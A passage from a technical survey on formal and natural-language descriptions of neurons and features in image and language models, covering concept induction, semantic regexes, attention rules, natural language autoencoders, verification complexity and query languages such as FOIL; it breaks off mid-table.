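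That doesn't follow, because the share of detections that are wrong depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show one. At most 84 of these would activate the neuron, since 83.6 percent of buffet images activate it at all. About 1,225 of the 9,900 images without a buffet would also activate it, so at least about 94 percent of the detections would be wrong.

Combining neurons is more promising. Neuron 22 is active on 99.4 percent of skyscraper images but also on 54.9 percent of other images. Four skyscraper neurons are all active at once on 80.6 percent of skyscraper images and 13.1 percent of other images. A richer language for describing neuron 22 could not separate the images this well, because the information is spread over several neurons.

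### The comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

The first of two rival methods, CLIP-Dissect, labels each neuron with a word from a list of 20,000 common English words. It chooses the word using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and needs no annotations. For the second method, the researchers gave GPT-4 the object annotations of a neuron's positive images and of a few negative ones, and asked which objects or "general scenario" distinguished the positive images. The last column of the table below averages the published rates for the neurons with confirmed labels.

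| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels | Neurons that passed the U test | Other images that activate these neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 56% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 | 49% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performs best, mainly because it produces the most distinct labels. It does produce more, and GPT-4's 14 even include near-duplicates such as "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene". But GPT-4 found confirmed labels for more neurons. (It may also deserve one more success in the test. For one of its two failures the paper gives a z-score of −2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the printed 0.164.)

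Much of the difference probably comes from the vocabulary. GPT-4 mostly answered with kinds of scene, such as "Bathroom" and "Street Scene", which are close to the categories the network was trained to tell apart. ECII couldn't give such answers because the researchers linked images to the ontology only through their objects. For neuron 8, ECII returned "shower stall AND cistern" and GPT-4 returned "Bathroom", and the new images confirmed both.

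In a second evaluation, the researchers tested whether the whole layer, rather than one neuron, carries information about a label. They trained a linear classifier for each label on the layer's 64 activations. Mean test accuracy was 0.915 for the 69 labels from concept induction, 0.916 for CLIP-Dissect's 22 and 0.876 for GPT-4's 21. They also report that the best 22 labels from concept induction average 0.960, but selecting the best third of any method's labels would raise its average.

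In a separate experiment, 265 participants compared lists of seven words meant to distinguish two sets of images. They chose GPT-4's list over ECII's 63 percent of the time, and lists written by people over ECII's 83 percent of the time.

### How much of the logic the formulas use

Of the 50 formulas, 17 are single labels and 33 join two labels with AND, such as "footboard AND chain". None contains OR, NOT, a quantifier or a number, so they are only as expressive as positive conjunctions, which can't describe "a dog or a cat".

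ADE20K outlines each object and records some of its parts, but the researchers used only whether an object occurs somewhere in the image, so no formula over their data can express where the footboard is or how many chains there are. ECII could in principle have returned formulas with OR or NOT, but none of its top answers contained either. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* that DL-Learner could have handled richer annotations but does not quite scale to a hierarchy of this size, so they had to give up a more expressive language to use the large ontology.

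Even the benefit of using AND is unclear. The researchers confirmed 8 of the 17 single labels and 12 of the 33 conjunctions. Neurons with confirmed conjunctions were activated by an average of 51 percent of the images that didn't match their label, compared with 64 percent for neurons with confirmed single labels. But these are different neurons, so the connective may not explain the difference. "Open fireplace AND coffee table" seems to fit neuron 41 well, since 88.5 percent of matching images activate it and 16.4 percent of other images do, but nobody reports how well "open fireplace" alone would fit.

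For two neurons the published figures do allow a comparison, since the error-margin analysis also covered formulas that ECII ranked lower:

| Neuron | Formula | Its images that activate the neuron | Other images that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | building | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| 0 | building AND dome | 90.4% | 78.2% |
| 63 | skyscraper | 94.4% | 51.6% |
| 63 | edifice AND skyscraper | 92.1% | 48.8% |

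The second label doesn't make a clear difference in either case. This is unsurprising for neuron 63, since every skyscraper is an edifice. The images also came from separate searches, and a search for two words doesn't guarantee that both objects are in the picture. Even a search for a single keyword can fail, as with one "cross walk" image that shows mostly sky and a sign.

The ontology's contribution is harder to assess. Dalal and colleagues credit the rich background knowledge for the number of good labels. An ontology helps most when it supplies a broader label for objects that have no label in common, as Animal did for the dog and the cat. Few of the 50 formulas contain such a label. Most use ordinary object names, such as "night table", "soap dispenser" and "fire hydrant", which the annotations could have supplied without a hierarchy. ECII might well have returned much the same formulas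 from a flat list of ADE20K's object names. Running it without the hierarchy would test this, but the group has not published such a run.

### Neurons in agricultural image models

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi tried a different vocabulary in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026). Networks that classify weeds or crop diseases can often predict the class from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with little or no plant in it, and the researchers wanted to know what the hidden neurons respond to in such patches. Since nobody had labeled the patches, they computed 338 numeric descriptors of each one, in 13 families covering properties such as edges, texture and brightness. They divided each descriptor's range into intervals and stored the results as an OWL ontology.

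In this ontology, a role leads from a patch to its value for a descriptor, and the value has an interval as its label. A formula can then take the form

∃gabor.[0.105, 0.150],

which means that a certain measure of striped texture lies between 0.105 and 0.150. This has the quantifier that the earlier formulas lacked, but the quantifier adds nothing. Each patch has exactly one value per descriptor, and no further roles lead on from the value. "Some value" and "every value" therefore mean the same, and "at least two values" is never true. Any formula over this data is equivalent to a Boolean formula whose labels are intervals. The researchers also built a separate ontology for each family of descriptors, so no formula can combine edges with texture.

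The study covered five datasets, five patch positions, four network architectures and three depths, with 50 neurons from each layer. For each neuron and family, it gave DL-Learner's CELOE algorithm 60 seconds to find a formula using 70 percent of the images, then tested the formula on the other 30 percent. It used the same 80 and 20 percent thresholds for strong and weak activation as before, but excluded images with zero activation.

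| Stage | Neuron-family pairs left |
|---|---|
| Selected for the study | 105,000 |
| CELOE returned a formula | 77,027 |
| The formula could be translated into intervals | 60,941 |
| At least three test images on each side | 48,013 |
| Activation significantly higher where the formula is true | 22,332 |
| Difference at least of medium size | 13,164 |

Dalal and colleagues tested whole formulas, although the paper's term for these cases, "neuron-feature pairs", suggests single descriptors. For each formula, they divided the test images into those that satisfy all its conditions and those that don't, then compared the neuron's activations in the two groups with a U test. They don't list the formulas, so it is unknown how many have more than one condition.

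The 13,164 validated formulas are 27.4 percent of those tested and 12.5 percent of all the cases. Chance can't explain most of them, because at a 5 percent significance level it would produce only about 2,400 significant results. But the researchers required only a modest difference in activation. They measured it with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random image satisfying the formula activates the neuron more than a random other image, minus the probability of the reverse. Their minimum of 0.33 corresponds to the image that satisfies the formula activating the neuron more in about two out of three pairs. A formula can meet this minimum and still miss many of the images that activate the neuron.

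On average, the researchers validated 40.2 percent of tested formulas at middle layers, 26.9 percent at somewhat deeper ones and 12.0 percent at the deepest. Part of this decline comes from the study's design, because a language model, Claude Sonnet, chose which families to test at which depth, and the two most successful, edges (64.5 percent) and Gabor texture (60.9 percent), were tested only at middle layers. But the rate also fell for families tested at all three depths. For Tamura texture, a set of measures such as coarseness and contrast, it fell from 55.2 to 46.6 to 33.6 percent.

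The vocabulary is again the most natural explanation. Deeper layers tend to respond to objects and their parts, which edge and texture measurements don't capture well. A low rate at those layers therefore doesn't mean that their neurons are harder to describe. The rate also didn't follow the networks' reliance on background. It was lowest for Cassava (19.2 percent), where that reliance is high, and highest for Sugarcane (40.5 percent), where it is moderate.

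### The missing comparison

Both studies show that a learner from the description-logic tradition can produce neuron descriptions that partly hold on new images. Neither tests whether a richer language helps, since their formulas never go beyond what Boolean logic can express. Their success rates can't be compared because the networks, vocabularies, learners and standards of success all differ.

A proper test would vary only the operators and keep the neurons, images, labels and search method the same. ADE20K would be suitable because a program could use its object outlines to count objects and compute roles such as "above" and "touches". A researcher could then search for the shortest good formula for each neuron in each language (single labels, conjunctions, Boolean formulas, EL and ALCQ) and compare the results on new images. A large ontology need not be an obstacle, since a program can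 compile a plain class hierarchy into the data before the search starts.

The new images would have to include pairs with the same objects in different arrangements, like the scenes p3 and n1, which Boolean formulas can't distinguish. A keyword search won't reliably find such pairs. Perhaps few neurons in the scene model respond differently to the two images in a pair, because a network can probably distinguish a bathroom from a highway by the objects alone.

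## Structured languages for features of language models

Relations between words are nearly essential to a language model, though a network that classifies scenes may rarely need relations between objects. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so no Boolean formula about which words occur can distinguish them. A feature of a language model has an activation at every *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the models discussed here, this activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

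Description logic can describe such features if the items in the dataset are token positions. The role "previous" links each position to the one directly before it, and "earlier" links it to every position before it. The table gives formulas, evaluated at the current token, for four kinds of pattern that matter in text.

| What matters | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "to" directly after a form of "expect" | To AND ∃previous.Expect |
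| Distance | "then" anywhere after "If" | Then AND ∃earlier.If |
| Absence | "com" after "://", with no "twitter" before it | Com AND ∃earlier.Slashes AND NOT ∃earlier.Twitter |
| Counting | at least three earlier uses of "games" | ≥3 earlier.Games |

Text is easier to work with than images in one respect, because nobody has to annotate the order of the words. The closed world assumption is also safe, since searching the text shows whether "twitter" occurs in it. But text doesn't come with labels for meanings, such as "a length of time" or "about politics", and many features respond to meanings. A language for such features can use only exact tokens, which makes formulas long, or it can include meanings, which someone then has to judge.

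### The case against plain English

Most descriptions of language-model features are English phrases written by another language model. Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that English, though intuitive and able to express almost anything, is a poor medium for technical decisions because it is vague, ambiguous and dependent on context. One GPT-4 description they examined, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't specify whether the neuron also responds to question marks. More than 30 percent of the descriptions in that dataset contain the vague phrase "related to". Similarly, "pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza.

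Huang and colleagues considered a restricted form of English with fewer ambiguities. But readers would need training to interpret it, so the researchers thought an existing formalism with an exact meaning, such as a programming language, might be better.

They also found a problem that clearer wording can't solve. In a second experiment, they tested whether neurons affect the model's output in the way their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it has for the year 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons they chose by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make the general point that a summary of the contexts in which a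 feature is active can't specify what suppressing it changes in the model. A formula for an activation set has the same limitation.

### Semantic regexes

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that a program can search for in text. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, extended the idea from strings to meanings. They looked through thousands of features and added a construct to their language whenever a recurring pattern called for one. The result has three basic elements and four ways to modify or combine them:

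- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches any grammatical form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches anything in that category of meaning, such as "red" or "blue".
- `@{:context politics:}(A)` matches A only where the text is about politics.
- `A B` matches A directly followed by B.
- `A|B` matches either A or B.
- `A?` makes A optional.

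One of their worked examples is a feature that an English description might call "durations of prison sentences". It is active on phrases such as "30 years", "ten months" and "1 month", always in texts about prison. These phrases have no string in common, which rules out a symbol, and they aren't forms of one word, which rules out a lexeme. They are all lengths of time, so the translation starts with `[:field duration:]`. Since the topic is also always the same, the full description is

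`@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`.

It matches "spent four years behind bars" but not "spent four years living in California".

Semantic regexes lack some operators that seem necessary for describing text. They have no negation or counting and, unlike ordinary regexes, no star for unlimited repetition or wildcard for any character. They can therefore express that "to" directly follows "expect", but not that "then" comes at any distance after "If", or that "twitter" is absent. The closest substitute is a context such as "conditional sentences", which describes the topic or setting instead of the pattern.

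### Are they as accurate as English?

Boggust and colleagues tested the language on sparse-autoencoder latents from GPT-2 small and from Gemma-2-2B, using two autoencoders of different sizes for Gemma. They sampled 100 features per layer for each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote a semantic regex for every feature, as well as English descriptions by two existing methods, and then also judged the results on six measures:

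- For *clarity*, it wrote new text from the description, and the researchers checked whether this text activated the feature.
- For *detection*, *responsiveness* and *purity*, it judged whether the description matched given texts. The three measures score these judgments in different ways.
- For *fuzzing*, it judged whether the description matched the highlighted tokens in a text.
- For *faithfulness*, the researchers amplified the feature while the subject model was writing, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the output matched the description.

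The researchers then tested whether semantic regexes are *non-inferior* to English, which here means less than 5 percent worse, with statistical significance. The table gives the mean score for max-acts, the better English method, and then for semantic regexes.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma, 16k latents | Gemma, 65k latents | Non-inferiority shown for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70; 0.68 | 0.59; 0.57 | 0.45; 0.47 | all three |
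| Detection | 0.86; 0.81 | 0.86; 0.79 | 0.85; 0.79 | GPT-2 small |
| Fuzzing | 0.88; 0.83 | 0.86; 0.77 | 0.85; 0.79 | none |
| Responsiveness | 0.87; 0.83 | 0.82; 0.76 | 0.79; 0.76 | Gemma, 65k |
| Purity | 0.78; 0.66 | 0.77; 0.58 | 0.75; 0.59 | none |
| Faithfulness | 0.52; 0.37 | 0.49; 0.38 | 0.40; 0.28 | none |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. Their results only partly support this, since they showed non-inferiority in only five of the eighteen cases, and purity was lower by 0.12 to 0.19. Semantic regexes did better against token-act-pair, the other English method. They scored higher on clarity for all three autoencoders, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for two.

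The scores suggest that semantic regexes are often too narrow. A narrow description can score well on clarity, because any text written from it will probably activate the feature, but it scores worse on the matching measures because it misses other texts that activate the feature. A weak judge doesn't seem to explain the gap, which persisted when the researchers repeated the test on 520 GPT-2 features with the more capable GPT-4o. The purity scores were 0.86 for max-acts and 0.74 for semantic regexes. Part of the gap may come from the number of examples rather than the language, because max-acts used twenty example texts per feature and the semantic-regex method used only ten.

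The clearest advantage of semantic regexes is brevity. Their median length is 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. They are also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different samples of text, it produced identical descriptions 33.6 percent of the time with semantic regexes, 12.2 percent with token-act-pair, and zero percent with max-acts. This consistency makes duplicate features easier to find. For example, two Gemma features that respond to the same word both got the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their English descriptions differed. The consistency comparison is a little unfair to English, though, because differently worded sentences can mean the same thing.

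### What people made of them

In a user study, 24 AI experts each read three English descriptions and three semantic regexes. For each, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. Participants did at least as well with the semantic regex on nine of the 12 features.

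Extra detail in the English descriptions sometimes misled participants. One feature was active on variants of "expected to", but its English description also mentioned anticipation of future events. One participant therefore wrote a sentence about the phrase "expected to" itself, intending it as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, rules out this mistake because it specifies only the wording.

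But short descriptions could also mislead. One feature is most active on days of the week within full sentences. Many participants who saw the description `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description mentioned specific events, so participants who saw it wrote longer phrases, which activated the feature more.

Participants could use the notation after only a short introduction and one example, which is evidence against Huang and colleagues' worry that a formal language requires special training. But the researchers had picked features with accurate descriptions in both languages, so the study shows how well people understand such descriptions but not how common they are.

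### Concise syntax without exact meaning

A semantic regex usually doesn't define exactly which text it matches, even though it looks like a formula. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a feature that is active on the names of famous musicians, such as "Taylor Swift". A reader could reasonably expect it to match "guitarist" too, and nothing in the syntax rules that out. In their experiments, GPT-4o-mini decided every match based on how it interpreted the words. This makes it hard to know whether a high score reflects a good description or the judging model's own skill at finding patterns, as Feldhus and Kopf point out about a similar scoring method.

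This also prevents formal reasoning. To prove that `[:field musician:]` is a special case of `[:field artist:]`, a program would need a complete list of what each field matches or an ontology that connects them. Even symbols aren't fully specified, since the language doesn't define whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit". Such a rule is easy to add, and a semantic regex made only of symbols would then stand for a finite list of strings, which a program can compare exactly with another such list. A researcher could also replace each field with a fixed list of words, which would turn it into an ordinary label. Contexts are harder to define with a list, because whether a text is about politics depends on the whole passage.

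Boggust and colleagues described 1,000 features per layer and found that descriptions of features in later layers have more components and use more fields. The descriptions therefore depend most on a language model's judgment in later layers, where features are hardest to describe.

### Rules from the attention weights

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features with rules that refer to other features of the network instead of meanings. It derives these rules from the network's weights instead of from a sample of texts that activate the feature.

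The rules describe features in the output of an *attention head*, the component of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens. At position t, a head computes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions i, with weights a(t,i) that add up to 1. A sparse autoencoder writes the head's input at each position as a sum of learned directions d_k with strengths f_k. If u is the direction that detects the output feature, its activation at position t is

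σ( Σᵢ a(t,i) · Σₖ f_k(i) · value(k) ), where value(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u.

The attention weights depend on the features of both positions:

a(t,i) is proportional to exp( Σ f_q(t) · f_k(i) · attn(q,k) ), where attn(q,k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k.

The second sum runs over all pairs of a feature q at the current position and a feature k at position i. W_V, W_Q and W_K are the head's weight matrices. value(k) measures how much k raises the output feature, and attn(q,k) measures how much attention q directs toward k. Three kinds of rule follow from these equations.

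A *skip-gram rule* arises when value(k) and attn(q,k) are both positive. If q is present now and k was present earlier, the head attends to k, and k raises the output. In one first-layer feature of GPT-2 small, k is "If" and q is "then", so the rule matches "If … then" with anything in between.

An *absence rule* arises when another feature k′ attracts even more attention from q but has a negative value. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that is active on "com" at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". The value of "://" is 0.119 and that of "twitter" is −0.007. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "://" has a weight of 6 before normalization and the other tokens have a total weight of 2 and values of 0. The sum is then 6/8 × 0.119, or about 0.09. Adding "twitter" with a weight of 18 reduces it to (6 × 0.119 − 18 × 0.007)/26, or about 0.02. Most of this drop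 comes from "twitter" taking attention away from "://" rather than from its negative value.

A *counting rule* arises when one feature raises the output, another lowers it, and both can occur several times. Suppose n tokens each have weight w and value v, and m tokens each have weight w′ and value −v′. If no other token affects the output, the weighted sum is positive exactly when n·w·v is greater than m·w′·v′. If w = w′ and v = v′, the feature is active when the first kind of token outnumbers the second. ALCQ can't express this rule for texts of unbounded length, because "at least k" compares a count with a fixed number.

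### How well the rules fit

Friedman and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. Because the input autoencoder has 24,576 latents, there are about 604 million pairs of k and q. For each output feature, they therefore kept the 100 latents with the highest values as k and, for each of these, the 100 best choices of q. They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by their estimated influence on a small training set. A feature's description is the OR of the best skip-gram rules, so it predicts activation whenever any of them matches.

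The researchers report that around 100 skip-gram rules can describe most of the features well. Recall rises as they add rules. Ranking by influence achieves higher recall with fewer rules, but at lower precision. The F1 score is generally lower in later layers, where features also need more rules. A hundred rules is far more than the usual cap of three labels for image neurons, and too many to take in at a glance.

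The precision figures are probably too favorable, because the negative examples were random texts in which the feature is inactive, and few of them would resemble the positive ones. Random sampling rarely finds examples that would expose a missing absence rule, such as a web address that contains "twitter". Descriptions based on top-activating texts can also miss such rules, because those texts show what activates a feature but not what suppresses it.

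To look for absence rules, the researchers took the strongest pair of k and q for each feature and checked the weights for a third feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value. They found one for most of the skip-gram features, and more often in higher layers. The negative value can be tiny, as it is for "twitter", so these features don't necessarily switch off completely when the suppressing feature is present. Only 5 to 25 percent of the texts that match a skip-gram also contain the suppressing feature. But activations were lower in those texts, and in the first layer they fell further as the researchers inserted more copies of a suppressing token. A formula without NOT wouldn't capture this effect. For counting rules, the paper gives only a few examples, such as a feature that tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times.

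Unlike semantic regexes, first-layer rules have an exact meaning. Each input to the first layer corresponds to a token, so a program can check a rule on any text without using a language model. In later layers, k and q are themselves features that need descriptions, and the parts of the network between the attention layers make any translation back into tokens approximate.

Theorists have proved that certain logics with similar operators match transformers as a whole. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies transformers with fixed numerical precision, standard attention restricted to earlier positions, and no separate encoding of position. These transformers can recognize exactly the sets of strings that a logic with AND, NOT and "at some earlier position" can define. The last operator works like ∃earlier, so the logic covers skip-grams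 and absence. It can also count to a fixed number by nesting, as in ∃earlier.(Games AND ∃earlier.Games) for two earlier uses of "games". But nesting can be very inefficient. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), a string of 1,000 a's needs a formula of depth 1,000, which translates into a transformer with 1,000 layers. An equally expressive logic with counting operators needs only depth 1, and one layer was enough in experiments. The logic in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) can also compare two counts, and *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports that this logic matches transformers with unlimited precision inside the attention computation. These proofs show that a formula exists for any such network, but Friedman and colleagues point out that this kind of work doesn't provide a method for extracting what a given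 network has learned.

### Descriptions without any restriction

At the other extreme, a description can be free text that a network has learned to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of a language model for this purpose. The first copy turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the second turns z back into a vector. Training minimizes the average of

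‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

The resulting text differs from a feature description because it is about everything the vector encodes at one token in one input. It has no extension to compare with an activation set.

The training objective doesn't require z to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text, and later penalized the first copy for departing too far from that style. The trained autoencoders recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing their texts or translating them into French lowers this figure only slightly, which suggests that the texts don't rely on a hidden code.

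The method has helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the text for a poem, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited texts. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. But the texts contain many false statements about the input, especially about details, so the researchers advise reading them for recurring themes and confirming any conclusion by other methods.

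Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training criterion. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. In their example, a text claims that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second could then be left out, or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the score. Steering can test such claims, as it did for the rhyme, but Šekrst and Geld argue that independent checks are least available where people most want to use the method, such as for finding a model's hidden objectives.

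*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from deliberately false summaries. By the end of training, 99.3 percent of the second autoencoder's claims about the input were implausible, yet it recovered 68 percent of the variance, against 70 percent for the first. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and a few accurate words may be enough to identify the activation. The baseline is weak, because more than 90 percent of the normally trained autoencoder's claims were also implausible. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more reliable, with 64 percent of its claims about themes and 24 percent of those about details judged plausible, but it recovers less of the variance (61 percent). So a better reconstruction score doesn't mean a truer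 description, and unlike the IoU of a formula, the score can't show which claims in the text are wrong.

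## Checking a description against the network

Researchers can score a description on a finite dataset, test it on held-out inputs, or prove that it is right about every possible input. Each check is stronger than the one before. "(Dog OR Cat) AND NOT Rug" had a perfect score on the five scenes, but that score doesn't show whether the formula is right about other scenes. A held-out test, like the one that used new images to check labels for hidden neurons, supports a conclusion about inputs that nobody has examined, but with a margin of error and only for inputs from the same source. A proof allows no exceptions, so an attempt to prove the formula would have failed because of scenes like p3, which has a dog on a sofa and a rug on the floor, even if nobody had thought of such scenes.

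Scoring a formula takes little compute, because evaluation time grows only with the formula's length times the size of the data. Counting and inverse roles don't change this. For ≥n r.C, a program goes through the pairs in r once and counts how many successors in ⟦C⟧ each thing has. For r⁻, it swaps the two members of each pair. With 10,000 scenes of ten objects each and 50,000 pairs in the role "on", a formula of size 7 takes fewer than two million steps. The network also has to process each scene once.

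This approach can't cover all inputs. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels come in 2⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10²³⁶.

### Why proofs are hard

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A few ReLU units are enough to encode a Boolean sentence. For (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂), let

- c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- c₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- u = ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂)

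Each c is 1 if its part of the sentence is false and 0 if that part is true, so u is active exactly when the whole sentence is true.

| x₁ | x₂ | c₁ | c₂ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same construction works for any AND of ORs. The description ⊥ is true of nothing, so it matches u exactly when no values of the variables make the AND of ORs true, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a ReLU unit is active exactly when a formula holds is therefore coNP-hard. The difficulty comes from the network, and a simpler description language wouldn't help, since ⊥ is already about as simple as a description can be.

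By contrast, a single violating input is enough to prove a mismatch. Running the network on that input and evaluating the formula takes polynomial time, even in ALCQI. For Boolean inputs of a fixed size, deciding whether a violating input exists is therefore NP-complete, and proving a match is coNP-complete.

The problem stays hard if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. The unit u must then also subtract, for each variable x, the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is x − ReLU(2x − 1). With these terms, u is silent on all inputs if no Boolean values satisfy the sentence.

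Programs called verifiers can nevertheless prove many properties of real networks. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that verification is NP-hard in general but that verifiers have improved rapidly. Many compute bounds on the value of each unit, so a short calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. In the small network above, if x₂ is 1 and x₁ is anywhere between 0 and 1, then c₁ and c₂ are both 0, so u is 1.

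If x₂ is 0, then c₁ is 1 − x₁ and c₂ is x₁, so they always add up to 1 and u is always 0. Simple bounds can't show this, because they only place c₁ and c₂ between 0 and 1, which leaves the same range for u. To show that u is 0, a program has to keep track of how the units depend on each other or split the inputs into cases. In a large network, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

### Labels without a definition

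These proofs assume that the labels are part of the input. An image model's input is pixels, and nobody has defined Dog in terms of pixels. Sälzer (2026) points out in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* that verification needs a precisely specified property. "This unit is active exactly when the image shows a dog" is too imprecise to prove, even with a faster verifier.

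One way around this is to use a second network, such as a segmentation model, to define the label. A proof would then show that the feature agrees with that network, even where the network is wrong, as when it mistakes a tank for an arcade machine. Another way is to start from a labeled photo and assume that tiny changes to its pixels don't affect what it shows. A verifier can then try to prove that the feature stays active for every image within a small distance of the photo. Such a proof covers a huge number of images, but none that differ much from the original.

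The tokens in the first-layer attention rules for GPT-2 have exact labels, but the fields and contexts of semantic regexes do not. Tables of yes-or-no answers also have exact labels, and most work on provable explanations uses models with inputs of this kind.

### A language for questions about a model

Papers on provable explanations usually explain a model's final output, but their methods apply to any function from Boolean inputs to true or false. An internal unit with a threshold can be such a function.

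Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, proposed a query language called FOIL, for "first-order interpretability logic". Its quantifiers range over *partial inputs*, which can leave some variables open. With "?" for an open value, (1, ?, 0) is a partial input for a model with three variables, and its *completions* are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). FOIL has two relations:

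- Pos(x) means that x has no open values and that the model's output for it is positive.
- x ⊆ y means that y has the same value as x wherever x has one.

One of their examples is a bank's model with seven variables, of which the fifth records whether an applicant has children and the sixth whether the applicant is married. Whether the model ever accepts a married person without children is the query

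∃x (Pos(x) AND (?, ?, ?, ?, 0, 1, ?) ⊆ x).

FOIL can also define AllPos(x), which means that every completion of x is positive, and AllNeg(x), which means that every completion is negative. These are enough to verify a conjunction. Suppose the input variables are Dog, Sofa and Rug. If AllPos(1, 1, ?), AllNeg(0, ?, ?) and AllNeg(?, 0, ?) are all true, then the unit is active exactly when "Dog AND Sofa" holds. The first guarantees perfect precision on all possible inputs, and the other two guarantee perfect recall.

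Most queries in this field concern a single input. A *weak abductive explanation* of an input is a subset of its values that fixes the model's output, whatever values the other variables take. It is an *abductive explanation* if every value in it is needed to fix the output, and a *minimum* abductive explanation if no other explanation has fewer values.

*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2024) proves that FOIL can express the first two notions but not the third. One example is a model that is positive if its first n variables are all 1 or its last p variables are all 1. For the all-1s input, each block is an abductive explanation. The second block is a minimum explanation if p = n, but not if p = n + 1. Each FOIL formula has a fixed quantifier depth, and if n is large enough, no formula of that depth can distinguish the two cases.

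FOIL queries can also take too much computation to evaluate. For every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is hard for that level, even when the model is a decision tree. This is because "there is" and "for all" can alternate in a query, and each ranges over exponentially many partial inputs. Under standard assumptions, a program can't answer such queries with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver.

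### ExplAIner

In July 2026, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, presented a language that can express more of the explanations people want and costs less to evaluate. It adds a relation x ≼ y, which means that y has at least as many values as x. It also restricts how a query can combine quantifiers, in three layers:

1. The atomic layer contains all first-order formulas over ⊆ and ≼. They don't depend on the model, and a program can evaluate them in polynomial time.
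2. The quantified layer combines atomic formulas with AllPos and AllNeg, using AND, OR and NOT. It then allows "there is", as well as "for all" over partial inputs with exactly one value. A model with n variables has only 2n of those, so a program can go through them one by one. Evaluation is in NP.
3. The top layer combines formulas from the quantified layer with AND, OR and NOT.

A query can still contain an unrestricted "for all", written as "NOT there is NOT", but it can't alternate "for all" with "there is". Each query therefore needs only a fixed number of SAT calls, however large the model. This holds for any type of model for which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time.

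ExplAIner can express minimum abductive explanations, the fewest changes to an input that would alter the output, and the most changes that would leave the output the same. It can also express whether a variable's value appears in every abductive explanation or in at least one.

### One query on a small tree

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that recognizes common hollyhocks by four properties: deciduous foliage (x₁), heart-shaped leaves (x₂), large flowers (x₃) and a light green stem (x₄). The model has six paths when written as a decision tree.

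| Path | Output |
|---|---|
| x₂ = 1, x₁ = 1 | hollyhock |
| x₂ = 1, x₁ = 0 | other |
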